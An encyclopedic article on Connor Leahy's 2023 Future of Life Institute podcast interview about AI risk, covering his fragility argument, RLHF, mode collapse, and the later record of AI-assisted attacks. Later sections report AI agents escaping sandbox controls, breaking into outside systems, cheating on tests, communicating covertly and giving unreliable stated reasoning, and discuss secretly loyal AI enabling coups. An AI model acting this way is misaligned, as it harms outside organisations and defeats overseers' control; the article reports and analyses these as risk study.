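# Connor Leahy on AI Safety and Why the World Is Fragile (Future of Life Institute Podcast, 2023)

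## What is this episode, and how was it received?

The Future of Life Institute's *Connor Leahy on AI Safety and Why the World is Fragile* is a podcast interview, released on 26 January 2023, about how artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe and whether anyone could prevent one. The host, Gus Docker, interviews Connor Leahy, who at the time ran Conjecture, a London company working on AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do what its users or makers want. Leahy argues that civilisation copes well with small shocks but badly with very large ones, that AI could cause a very large one, and that humanity will probably fail to stop it. He does not think failure is inevitable, and more than half of the hour-long interview is about who might help to avoid it.

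The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce catastrophic and existential risks (those that threaten human survival or would permanently ruin the future) from AI, biotechnology, nuclear weapons and climate change. It makes grants, runs educational projects and lobbies the United Nations, the US government and the European Union. Leahy was therefore speaking to a sympathetic audience. Docker accepts most of his premises and never asks, for instance, whether machines as capable as people are possible. He pushes harder on the remedies, asking whether a slowdown would just give the lead to a less scrupulous laboratory and whether government money for safety would end up paying for more powerful AI.

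### Leahy before the interview

Leahy, a German-American researcher, came to AI safety through building language models, programs that learn to predict text. In 2019, while OpenAI was withholding the full version of its model GPT-2, Leahy, then an undergraduate, trained a model of the same size in his dormitory room. It was weaker than even the smallest GPT-2, and he later admitted that his measurements had been faulty. In July 2020 he founded EleutherAI with Sid Black and Leo Gao, an open collective of researchers who set out to reproduce GPT-2's much larger successor, GPT-3, and release it for free, partly so that safety researchers would have large models to study. They published a training dataset called The Pile in December 2020, followed by the models GPT-Neo, GPT-J, and, in February 2022, GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

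Leahy co-founded Conjecture with Black and Gabriel Alfour in March 2022. Its April announcement (Conjecture, 2022) listed investors including Nat Friedman, Patrick and John Collison, Andrej Karpathy and Sam Bankman-Fried. The company was for-profit from the start. Its founders expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks people can do, to arrive soon and to come from existing machine-learning methods. They planned to train and study advanced models while avoiding capabilities research, the work that makes AI more powerful rather than safer.

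Conjecture also kept its research private by default and reviewed everything before publication, out of concern for infohazards, which are true information that could cause harm if it spread. Leahy applies this policy in the interview. When asked how AI could go wrong, he describes a general class of scenarios but declines to give the ones he finds most likely, so listeners can't weigh what he regards as his best evidence.

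By January 2023 the company had moved on from its first research plans to try to build limited systems that reason as people do, an approach it called cognitive emulation. Leahy doesn't mention the idea in this conversation.

### The other interviews

This was the second of three weekly episodes with Leahy. The first, *Connor Leahy on AI Progress, Chimps, Memes, and Markets* (2023), came out on 19 January and covers what AGI is and how soon it might come. Leahy defines AGI as AI that has "the thing that humans have that chimps don't". He would count a system as AGI if, given the problem of predicting the shapes of proteins, it invented DeepMind's AlphaFold program by itself. He also admits to using a looser definition, a system that can learn any task to human level with reasonable effort, and thinks GPT-3 arguably met it already.

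Some of the second episode makes more sense after the first. When Leahy says an AI in training suddenly "doesn't use hand axes anymore", he is alluding to a long passage about early humans in the first episode, a week earlier. He says they made the same stone tools for about 70,000 years and then abruptly developed art and new technology.

The third instalment, *Connor Leahy on Aliens, Ethics, Economics, Memetics, and Education* (2023), appeared on 2 February. It is a lightning round of short questions and follows directly from this conversation, which Docker ends by proposing that they move on to it.

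Leahy returned to the podcast twice that spring. *Connor Leahy on AGI and Cognitive Emulation* (2023), released on 13 April, opens with more than fifteen minutes on GPT-4, then covers the research programme he had skipped in January. A week later, in *Connor Leahy on the State of AI and Alignment Research* (2023), he and Docker compared the leading laboratories and the main technical approaches to alignment. His next appearance, on 22 November 2024, was *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI* (2024). It centres on *The Compendium*, a document on the risks of AGI, and spends about fourteen minutes on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human at nearly everything. In January 2023 Leahy had called talk of superintelligence a distraction from the simpler catastrophe he wanted people to grasp first.

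ChatGPT was two months old when this episode came out, and OpenAI did not release GPT-4 until March. The Future of Life Institute podcast had already devoted an episode to ChatGPT on 15 December, with the researcher Anders Sandberg, but neither Docker nor Leahy mentions ChatGPT here. Docker's example of a current AI tool is GPT-3, and Leahy's example of recent progress is a DeepMind agent that taught itself to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft. Leahy also contrasts GPT-4 with GPT-3, a comparison his listeners had to take on trust because the public could not yet try GPT-4.

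### How the hour divides

The Future of Life Institute recording runs 65 minutes and 5 seconds. The official timestamps divide it into a 47-second introduction and eight questions.

| Question | Starts at | Time spent | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the best way to understand AI safety? | 00:47 | 9 min 3 s | The control problem, infohazards, fragility |
| Why is the world relatively stable? | 09:50 | 5 min 28 s | Why few people attempt mass harm; AI without scruples |
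| Is the main worry human misuse of AI? | 15:18 | 7 min 29 s | Harm that nobody intended; how models acquire goals |
| Can humanity solve AI safety? | 22:47 | 7 min 19 s | Why Leahy expects failure |
| Can we slow down AI development? | 30:06 | 7 min 7 s | China, rival American companies, state power |
| How should governments regulate AI? | 37:13 | 3 min 56 s | Informing officials; public money for alignment |
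| How do we avoid misallocating AI safety government grants? | 41:09 | 9 min 53 s | Military uses, party politics, risk-taking by funders |
| Should AI safety research be done by for-profit companies? | 51:02 | 14 min 3 s | Startups, patrons, promises to share profits |

The episode spends about 29 minutes on the danger and about 35 on possible remedies. Regulation gets the least time of any question, and whether companies should do safety research for profit gets the most. That is the only subject on the list in which Leahy had a direct financial interest, which he discloses to listeners.

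### What Leahy means by the problem

Docker begins by asking how to frame AI safety, given how many framings there are. Leahy replies that he has grown more pragmatic and now keeps the scope small, since broad definitions mostly lead to arguments. He wants an AI system "to do what I want it to do, whatever that means". He then narrows this to "controlling a strong system using a weaker system", where the human is the weaker system. He calls this the control problem, or alignment.

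That definition doesn't depend on machine consciousness, a theory of human values or any particular level of intelligence. "Strong" only has to mean stronger than whoever is in charge. This makes the definition hard to dismiss as science fiction, which is presumably why he likes it.

Leahy's definition is also narrower than the conversation that follows. If a government orders an obedient AI to sabotage a rival state and the AI complies, that government has no control problem by his definition, though everyone else has a serious problem. Leahy spends a good part of the interview on cases of this kind. Docker's later summary has a similar gap. He describes things going off the rails when an AI's goals diverge from those of humanity "or from the goals of the lab or company" that built it, but an AI could share its company's goals and still diverge from humanity's.

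Leahy's early argument relies on two more terms. He calls the world *fragile*, meaning that it can withstand small and medium shocks but not very large ones. This differs slightly from everyday usage, in which even a small shock can break something fragile. He uses *minimum viable catastrophe* for the least extreme AI scenario that would still ruin everything. He adapts the phrase from the startup term "minimum viable product", the simplest version of a product worth releasing, and uses the idea to persuade people who would stop listening if he mentioned superintelligence.

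The part about losing control requires some background in machine learning. Developers train a model by adjusting its parameters to reduce an error score called the training loss, which for a language model measures how badly it predicts text. The model assigns a probability p to each word or word fragment that actually comes next, and the loss is the average of −log p. With natural logarithms, the score for a word is 0 if the model gave it a probability of 1, about 0.69 if it gave one half, and about 4.6 if it gave one in a hundred. Loss tends to fall smoothly as models grow. In the 19 January episode of the Future of Life Institute show, Leahy complained that people read too much into those smooth curves, because the curves predict the loss but not which tasks a model will be able to do.

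Developers then usually train the model further to make it helpful and polite. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate the model's outputs, and a second model learns to predict those ratings. The developers then adjust the original model to produce more of what the second model scores highly. This spreads the raters' preferences across billions of numbers that nobody can read directly. Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a trained model, and both men agree that it lags behind the models themselves.

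The remaining terms come up in the second half of the episode. Race dynamics are the pressure on each developer to keep going because others might overtake it. Docker's question about less scrupulous laboratories concerns this pressure. A windfall clause is a company's promise to share extreme profits from AI with the public. Docker raises it near the end as a way for companies to commit themselves before they earn those profits.

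### The record and the reception

Leahy's words take a little work to check because neither of the Future of Life Institute's pages for the episode has a transcript. Almost four years after the release, the official page still has "Coming soon" where the transcript should be. The institute's separate podcast site files *Connor Leahy on AI Safety and Why the World is Fragile* under "Existential Risk". The 19 January interview does have an official transcript, with the speakers' names.

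This Future of Life Institute episode has a machine transcript on Zencastr, a podcast platform. The transcript runs from the greeting to the lead-in to the lightning round, but it has many errors. The host, Gus Docker, appears as "Gus Stocker", the alignment problem as "the lightning problem", and an infohazard as an "intro hazard". These errors are easy to correct, but the lack of speaker labels causes more trouble because Docker often restates Leahy's point in his own words, and both speakers' words run together in one paragraph. For instance, Docker's summary about diverging goals could easily be mistaken for Leahy's.

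Some of the imprecision comes from Leahy himself. He tells several stories from memory and warns that he may have details wrong, and towards the end he attributes some of his cynicism to being in "podcast mode". His examples need checking before they can be relied on.

No review of the episode or forum thread devoted to it has turned up. The Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with threats to human survival, shared it in a blog post on the day of release. Lifeboat's *Connor Leahy on AI Safety and Why the World is Fragile* (2023) contains only the YouTube video and the Future of Life Institute's own description, timestamps and links. Another AI podcast re-aired Leahy's April interview as a bonus episode, The Cognitive Revolution's *Connor Leahy on AGI, GPT-4, and Cognitive Emulation w/ FLI Podcast*.

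Leahy drew plenty of reaction in 2023, including a long forum critique of Conjecture, but that was about the company and how he ran it, not this episode.

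## Why does Leahy call the world fragile, and what could people do to it with AI?

In the Future of Life Institute interview, Leahy first calls the world "unstable", then corrects himself to "fragile". His argument from there has three steps:

1. Societies protect themselves well against the troubles they meet often, and badly against very large ones that come once in decades or centuries.
2. Few people want to cause mass harm, and most of those who do are incapable of it.
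3. AI could give such people capable, obedient help without scruples. Their incapacity would then stop protecting everyone else.

This is his minimum viable catastrophe, and it doesn't require an AI with its own goals. He doesn't think it is the most likely disaster, because he expects AI to go wrong without anyone intending it before this happens.

### Small shocks and large ones

Leahy says that people trade volatility for "blow up risks", and connects this with "black swans", the writer Nassim Taleb's term for rare, extreme events that almost nobody foresees. For example, an insurer that keeps no reserves for an earthquake makes steady profits until one bankrupts it. Leahy thinks governments behave the same way. He sees COVID as a warning of what a much worse pandemic could do, and complains that governments reacted by cutting their pandemic budgets.

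He considers the Black Death a larger shock than the Second World War, and the war larger than anything since. He calls both the 2008 financial crisis and COVID "a medium at most". In the machine transcript he then says that COVID "was as bad as the Spanish flu", but "was" is probably a mishearing of "wasn't", since he is arguing that COVID was not a very large shock.

The death estimates support that reading. The 1918 flu killed about 50 million people according to GZERO Media's *Worried Sick*, and between 50 and 100 million according to *Plagues*, from Dan Snow's History Hit. The World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths during the first two years of COVID. The world had roughly 1.8 billion people in 1918 and 7.8 billion in 2020, so the flu killed about 3 to 6 per cent of humanity and COVID about 0.2 per cent. The Black Death was far worse than either, killing perhaps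 half of all Europeans between 1347 and 1351, according to John Green's podcast essay on plague.

The ranking is sound, but it doesn't show that the world is fragile. Cairo lost at least a third of its people in the eight months from the summer of 1348 and is still a great city. Leahy himself says that humanity got through disasters bigger than COVID "just fine". To show that the world is nevertheless "not at all resistant" to big shocks, he would have to show either that modern societies break more easily than medieval ones or that AI could do something worse than the plague did. He doesn't argue for the first, and he tries to show the second in the rest of his case.

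### Why so few people try

Leahy describes a conversation with a senior government official about why nobody carries out the attacks that the two of them could think up. He attributes this partly to goodness, since people may hate one person but rarely want to hurt many at random, and partly to incompetence. He thinks most people with a taste for cruelty are impulsive and soon end up in prison, and that the brilliant, charming sociopath is the visible exception. He offers no figures for these claims.

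His main example is the Tylenol poisonings. In 1982 someone poisoned bottles of Tylenol, a painkiller, on shop shelves in the United States. Seven people died, and copycats followed. Leahy has the outline right, though he places the case in "the seventies or eighties" and speaks of dozens of imitations, where *Time* magazine reported hundreds. Manufacturers added tamper-resistant seals, and the US government made product tampering a federal crime.

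He takes the lesson from a LessWrong post by Davis Kingsley, *Terrorism, Tylenol, and dangerous information*, dated 12 May 2018 in GreaterWrong's *Information Hazards*. Shops had sold unsealed medicine for decades. According to Kingsley, the attacks started so late because the sort of people who would commit them hadn't thought of it.

Leahy's caution about infohazards follows from this. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" in 2011, according to LessWrong's *Information Hazards*. Leahy says he tends to think about how he could get around security systems, and that he came to realise ideas obvious to him are not obvious to most dangerous people. The scenarios he withholds involve particular people doing stupid things.

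The Tylenol case has another possible explanation, though. The imitators learned from the news not only that the crime was possible, but also that it had worked and had terrified the country. If news of a successful attack encourages imitators more than the idea alone does, staying silent about hypothetical attacks prevents less harm than Leahy supposes. Silence can also keep people who could fix a weakness from learning about it.

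Leahy's other story illustrates that cost. Five or ten years before the interview, an official in a government office asked senior colleagues what protected them from a drone attack through the large window. Nothing did, and the colleagues made excuses. The government later installed anti-drone defences, which is why Leahy feels free to tell the story. He names neither the country nor the official, so listeners can't check it.

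In both cases, a weakness went unnoticed for years until someone exploited it or pointed it out, and then others fixed it. This fits Leahy's claim that societies learn from small shocks. But neither case shows the kind of weakness his argument depends on, one whose first exploitation would do too much damage for anyone to learn from it.

### The loyal sociopaths

Leahy then asks the listener to imagine an AI system with an IQ of 90 or 100 that is perhaps rather bad at planning. But it has read every book, forgets nothing, works faster than any person and can run many copies of itself at once. Whoever controls it would have workers that don't tire or report their employer.

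He calls such systems sociopathic rather than evil, meaning that they have no desire to hurt anyone and no reluctance to do so. Someone who wants to be president doesn't normally consider killing the incumbent, but a program that only optimises the goal it receives has no taboo against this unless its makers add one.

Leahy asks security officials how they would defend themselves if an adversary had "100 perfectly loyal sociopaths" as clever as John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped found game theory and modern computing. He says they all tell him they couldn't. He calls this an "existence proof" that the world is unstable.

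But the officials were reacting to a hundred geniuses, so their alarm is poor evidence about a system of average intelligence. Many average workers can replace a brilliant one when a job divides into routine parts, but not when it depends on an insight that none of them would have. As models improve, the two versions of the thought experiment become more alike. The mismatch therefore weakens Leahy's claim about how little AI a catastrophe would require more than his general fear. "Existence proof" is also too strong a term for experts' agreement about a hypothetical enemy.

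The thought experiment also leaves the defenders without AI. A government or a large company could presumably afford more copies than a criminal gang. Whether that would be enough depends on whether the extra intelligence helps attack or defence more, which Leahy says very little about.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Nick Bostrom had already made a more careful version of the argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He proposed that if technology keeps advancing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from acting illegally, there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation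 even if doing so greatly harmed them.

Bostrom also defines the disaster he means as one that kills at least 15 per cent of the world's population or cuts global economic output by more than half for over a decade. Neither COVID nor the 1918 flu was nearly that large. Leahy never gives a threshold for a "big" shock, which makes his claim harder to test.

Leahy's scenario most closely matches Bostrom's "Type-1" vulnerability, in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual would probably devastate civilisation with it. A technology that could kill billions in a single use needn't be very easy to use to qualify, but one that does moderate harm with each use must be easy enough for many people to use.

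Bostrom's reasoning shows why it wouldn't be enough for most people to be good. If N people can cause a disaster, and each would independently do so with probability p, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is one in a million, that chance is about 0.1 per cent with a thousand capable people but above 99.99 per cent with ten million, even though nobody has become more malicious. Leahy would add that malice and ability rarely go together at present, so even fewer people have both than this calculation suggests, and that AI would also remove that protection.

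Bostrom is more tentative than Leahy. He considers it an open question whether his hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also accepts that vulnerabilities can close again when someone invents an affordable defence.

### The case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, put much more weight on such defences. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that AI resembles earlier general-purpose technologies and that society can adapt to it in similar ways.

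Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Leahy that nobody should rely on a model to refuse harmful requests. Developers train models to refuse them, but whether a request is harmful often depends on information the model doesn't have. For example, a model can write a persuasive email without any information about whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster. They conclude that the main defences belong at the points of attack, in email filters, secure software and controls on dangerous biological materials. These protect people whether or not the attacker used AI.

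They also expect AI to help defenders, often more than it helps attackers. A computer system's owners can inspect it from the inside and fix its flaws before an outsider finds them. Google, for example, has added language models to the tools it uses to test open-source software. Restricting powerful AI to a few organisations could deprive defenders of it, and would leave society badly exposed if a model leaked.

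Their follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), supports this with the history of the internet. Early computer worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and teenagers could knock leading websites offline. People responded with better software, faster repairs and rewards for reporting flaws, without placing general restrictions on computers. Automated tools have for years found flaws on a scale no human could match, and they became a standard part of defence.

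The follow-up also comes closer to Leahy's view in conceding that an attacker doesn't have to wait while large organisations slowly adopt AI. It says schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are under-defended and face "real risk" if AI temporarily upsets the balance. It calls the US government's record on building resilience "underwhelming", which is close to Leahy's complaint that societies neglect rare disasters.

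It is still disputed whether the internet is a good guide to the worst cases. Defenders get plenty of practice against cyberattacks, which are frequent and mostly survivable, but they might get none against a biological attack. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that a biological attack would still require materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can guard those now. This is a good reply to the claim that an AI adviser makes anyone dangerous, but it depends on governments, which the two say have neglected this work.

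### Attacks with AI so far

Few cyberattacks using AI were known when Leahy spoke. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database of cyberattacks in which the attackers are known or credibly suspected to have used AI, has 5 entries for 2023, 27 for 2024, 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. AI has also taken on a larger role, running at least part of the attack, rather than just assisting a person, in 13 of the 2025 cases and 79 of the 2026 cases. The database counts published reports, and 201 of its 289 entries rest on a single independent publisher, so part of the rise may come from closer attention.

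One of the best-known cases resembles Leahy's hostile intelligence service. In September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, detected what its report calls *the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), and blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers manipulated Claude Code, a programming tool, into trying to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Some attempts succeeded, according to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025). The sociopaths in Leahy's thought experiment are perfectly loyal, but these attackers had to trick the AI, and Anthropic could ban their accounts.

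Later evidence bears on Leahy's claim that incompetence protects the world. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases include a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations and a group of Chinese undergraduates producing tools for exploiting software flaws. The cybersecurity news site CyberScoop summarised the report as finding that AI had removed state hackers' skill advantage over lone criminals. In a separate analysis of 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse, Anthropic found that "orchestration", the ability to organise the AI's work, separated the dangerous users from the rest, and that technical skill no longer did.

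So some ability still matters, though of a different kind. Anthropic also sees only the misuse it catches. According to WDBO, it wrote in the September report that its cases "aren't typical misuse".

In November 2026, Google described what it called the first fully automated AI cyberattack, by Russian-speaking hackers. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that such tools give up stealth for speed and leave conspicuous traces. Fixes already existed for the software flaws the system exploited, according to Markovic (2026) in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*. Both details support the case for resilience, at least for organisations that install their updates, though many evidently don't keep up. The same month, Switzerland confirmed its first five cases of attacks using AI agents. Four succeeded, including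 two against operators of critical infrastructure, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026).

None of these attacks came close to being a big shock in Leahy's sense. They are good evidence that AI makes malicious people more capable, but they aren't yet evidence that the added capability can overwhelm a society.

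### Seizing power without accomplices

Leahy remarks that an AI staff would never inform on its employer. This points to a protection missing from his list, since large crimes need accomplices, who can refuse or talk. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, examines what would happen if someone trying to seize power no longer needed accomplices.

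Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, which limits what they can do. AI systems loyal to one person could replace those people before a coup, and could replace the new ruler's remaining supporters afterwards. Strikes and civil disobedience would become much less effective. Davidson and colleagues add that someone could build AI systems that have secret loyalties, pass safety tests, and give the next generation of AI the same loyalties. They think the people most likely to attempt this are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies, whereas Leahy describes the typical malicious person as a failure who ends up in prison.

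The report assumes AI far more capable than the AI in Leahy's minimum scenario. Its systems surpass the best human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons development and cyber offence, and can control robots that replace soldiers. The report does not estimate how many leaders would attempt a coup.

Their analysis also shows a weakness in the case for resilience, which depends on defenders having AI about as good as the attackers'. A head of a company or state with exclusive access to the most capable systems would face no defenders with comparable AI. The report therefore recommends that developers share those systems among several independent institutions, and that armed forces buy their AI from more than one supplier.

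## Why does he expect people to lose control of AI?

On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Docker sums up the danger as tools like GPT-3 in the hands of people whose goals conflict with everyone else's. Leahy answers that it is worse than that. He calls a world with obedient AI sociopaths "one of the better timelines", because he expects humanity to die before reaching it. To build obedient AI, somebody would first have to solve the control problem, at least for one owner.

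In Leahy's main prediction, developers keep scaling up systems that gather data from the internet and practise in games and simulations. The training loss falls exactly as expected, but new abilities appear that nobody planned. People give the systems clerical work and programming, and all goes well for a while. Then the systems start taking actions that nobody understands, and their developers shrug this off, apply some RLHF and carry on. Leahy describes the turning point as "and then something weird happens". He admits that this version persuades government officials less well.

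The part about loss is sounder than it may look, because loss is an average and a skill that matters for only a few words barely changes it. Suppose a skill affects one word in a thousand, and acquiring it raises the probability the model gives those words from 0.1 to 0.9. The loss on each of those words falls by ln 9, or about 2.2, but the average falls by only 0.0022. A developer watching the loss curve would not notice a change that small, even if the skill were dangerous.

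A system can pick up an unplanned skill and still follow instructions, so Leahy also needs to explain why it would pursue aims that nobody gave it. He compares AI to people, who developed culture and ideologies without anyone intending it. His fuller answer is about how companies train models to behave.

### RLHF and Leahy's objection to it

RLHF depends on the second model, which learns to predict people's ratings. Developers usually train this "reward model" on comparisons, where a person sees two or more answers to the same request and picks the best. The model gives each answer a score r, and the developers adjust it until the gaps between scores match the raters' choices. In the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If the scores are equal, the probability is 50 per cent, and if A leads by two points, it is about 88 per cent.

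If developers then train the original model too hard for high scores, it produces strange text that the reward model scores too highly. They therefore usually subtract a penalty of β × log(p_new/p_old) from the score, where p_new and p_old are the probabilities that the adjusted and original models assign to the same answer, and β controls how far the adjusted model can drift from the original.

RLHF makes small changes to a very long list of numbers, 175 billion in Leahy's example, and nobody writes down what people want at any point. He calls this "encoding human preferences in the ontology of weight diffs", meaning that it expresses them in terms no person thinks in. He imagines an alien who studies humanity, announces that people really love something with a nonsense name, and goes off to do it. He thinks it is unfair to call RLHF an alignment technique.

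Leahy worries about how a model will behave in situations that nobody thinks to test. Its preferences are stored in billions of numbers that nobody can read, so people can check them only by watching what it does. Being unreadable doesn't necessarily make the preferences wrong. The model's grammar is stored in the same numbers, and nobody worries about it because anyone can read the sentences it writes.

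### The model with a favourite number

His example comes from *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), published by his company, Conjecture, which compares two OpenAI models. OpenAI trained davinci, the original GPT-3, only to predict text, and trained text-davinci-002 further to follow instructions. The researcher, who writes as janus, asked each model for a random integer between 0 and 100.

The answers from davinci were spread fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. Under other wordings of the question, its top choice was usually 97, 33 or 42, with a probability of roughly 10 to 70 per cent. An even spread would give each number about 1 per cent. Leahy tells Docker that the model put almost all its probability on two numbers, a stronger claim than the published result supports.

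People are also bad at inventing random numbers, so a model that imitates them ought to be somewhat biased. To get round this, janus tried prompts in which the number came from a fair die, and text-davinci-002 favoured the highest number. But the bias depended on the format. When the prompt imitated a Python programming session, text-davinci-002 gave a more even spread than davinci.

The post's original title attributed the oddities to RLHF. According to Conjecture, janus had spent months describing them to dozens of people as effects of RLHF, and none of them objected. Then several credible sources said that OpenAI hadn't used RLHF on this model, text-davinci-002. A follow-up, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, says OpenAI had trained it to imitate highly rated answers. The follow-up found the narrowing worse in text-davinci-002 than in models with RLHF, some of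 which gave more varied answers than the models they started from. Leahy mentions the correction in the interview, with the caveat that it depends on OpenAI telling the truth.

So the experiment is poor evidence against RLHF in particular. It does support his wider point that training on human approval can leave habits nobody chose. The post also lists cases that did involve training against a reward model. One OpenAI model, over-trained to write summaries that people would like, ended up using a fixed template that included misspellings. Another, rewarded for positive text, steered every story towards a wedding party.

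The model may have favourite numbers because nothing in its training rewards variety. A rater who sees a single answer of 97 has no reason to mark it down. Leahy calls this harmless and says newer models don't do it. The quirk is also very different from a goal, since the model did nothing to bring about more 97s.

### The incidents of 2026

A more serious case has occurred since. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models running as agents, which work through long tasks by themselves. The agents got around the controls that kept them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No human directed this, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents were mostly trying to cheat on the test. It had 898 tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models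 had never solved before the incident. Of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised, 93 per cent were among these 198.

To find the causes, OpenAI then used automated monitors to search the models' actions and written reasoning in the training records. In one training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible, elaborate cheating had become more common, including searching for hidden files and probing the limits of the tools provided. Training had reinforced this behaviour, which OpenAI thinks may have made the model more likely to use similar methods in the July tests. Some agents without any tool for communicating had also found ways to exchange messages, and OpenAI believes this habit spread from training in which other agents worked in teams.

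This example supports Leahy's argument much better than the random numbers do. His complaint about encoding raters' preferences doesn't apply, because the reward came from completing tasks. But OpenAI did reinforce behaviour it didn't want and hadn't noticed.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident of its own that month when it gave seven models a cybersecurity challenge with internet access on and the developers' misuse filters turned off. AISI's *Incident Report* says that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.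 Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs.

Parts of Leahy's prediction match these events. The agents did things nobody had asked for, and their abilities had outgrown their testers' precautions. AISI admits that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and was too slow to reconsider. OpenAI's response was also something like the shrug he predicted. One of its teams saw signs of the message board in late May, but the leaders who dealt with an outage in early July didn't know what it meant. They cleared the board unintentionally and restarted the tests, and the agents soon built another board.

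Other parts don't match what Leahy expected. He thought the trouble would come from harmless office work, but these systems were doing hacking tests with reduced safeguards, and some of the tasks were impossible or seemed so. OpenAI found that the instructions and software around its public product could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The behaviour also built up over weeks, and people missed the warning signs. The agents' immediate motive was clear, since they were trying to complete their tasks.

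People may understand the motive less well than that suggests. In October, AISI (2026) published an inquiry into how far failures of alignment had contributed. For its technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. If a model's stated reasons are this unreliable, investigators who read them may understand its actions less well than they think, which is close to what Leahy feared.

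Such incidents are rare, but the rate depends heavily on what one counts. Anthropic found four cases in which Claude models had broken into outside systems during misconfigured tests. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which doesn't cover the AISI case. But only 9.2 million of those transcripts showed enough sign of internet access for a closer look. In AISI's more tempting conditions, 8 per cent of runs went wrong.

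### One critical attempt

Docker points out that accidents happen even in nuclear plants and biological laboratories, despite their very strict rules, and asks whether humanity can do better with AI. Leahy replies that no law of physics forbids it and that people "have not yet obviously lost", but he expects them to fail in most timelines.

Ordinary science depends on mistakes that people can survive. If a bridge falls down, engineers find out why and build a better one. Leahy thinks a sufficiently powerful AI would end this process, because its makers couldn't switch it off and try again. The first such system would therefore have to work, and its makers would have to learn everything they needed from weaker ones.

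Developers can still learn a lot by releasing a model, seeing how it fails and fixing the next one, as happened with the favourite numbers. Leahy grants in passing that people "might be able to iterate on proto versions", but he doesn't pursue it, and his argument depends on how much such practice would help. It would help little if strong systems behaved well in tests but differently outside them, or if the fixes worked only while people could still recognise a bad answer. It would help more if AI gained power gradually, with many people watching, because there might then be no single critical attempt.

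The 2026 incidents partly support both sides. OpenAI and AISI learned from failures that did limited damage, which is how iteration should work. OpenAI is now training models to stop when a task is broken or impossible, and AISI is restricting internet access and adding monitors that watch each test as it runs. But AISI also judged that in several cases the margin had been narrow and had depended on human vigilance, which might not stop a more capable agent.

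### The bomb and the atmosphere

Leahy tells a story about Trinity, the first nuclear test, in July 1945, to show how people behave when everything depends on one attempt. He says calculations three days beforehand still gave a 30 per cent chance that the test would ignite the atmosphere, and that the scientists went ahead because a general was shouting at them.

The real story is much less alarming. In 1942, three years before the test, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the heat of an atomic bomb could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to keep the reaction spreading. Hans Bethe, who later led the bomb project's theoretical division, did the calculation and found this "incredibly unlikely". Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* includes a 1991 interview in which Bethe said the matter was "absolutely clear" before the test.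 On the day, he worried instead that the bomb wouldn't go off properly.

Three of the project's scientists explained the reasoning in a 1946 Los Alamos report, which Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes. However hot the air becomes, it loses energy through radiation faster than fusion can replace it, so the reaction dies out. The scientists reached this result even with deliberately pessimistic assumptions, but they wanted further work because they had few experimental measurements.

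The best-known odds come from Arthur Compton, who directed the project's Chicago laboratory. In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported that Compton had approved the test after calculating a chance of "slightly less" than one in three million, as Horgan recounts. Other versions put the chance at three in a million, sometimes as the most risk Compton would accept. Bethe objected that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there had never been any chance. Even if Buck was right, Leahy's figure is about 900,000 times too high.

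The physicists spotted a possible catastrophe early, checked it and found that they were safe, which is nearly the opposite of the lesson Leahy draws. But their example also supports him in one way, because they could rule out disaster only by understanding the forces between nuclei well, and nobody can do an equivalent calculation for a large trained model.

### How others rate the risk

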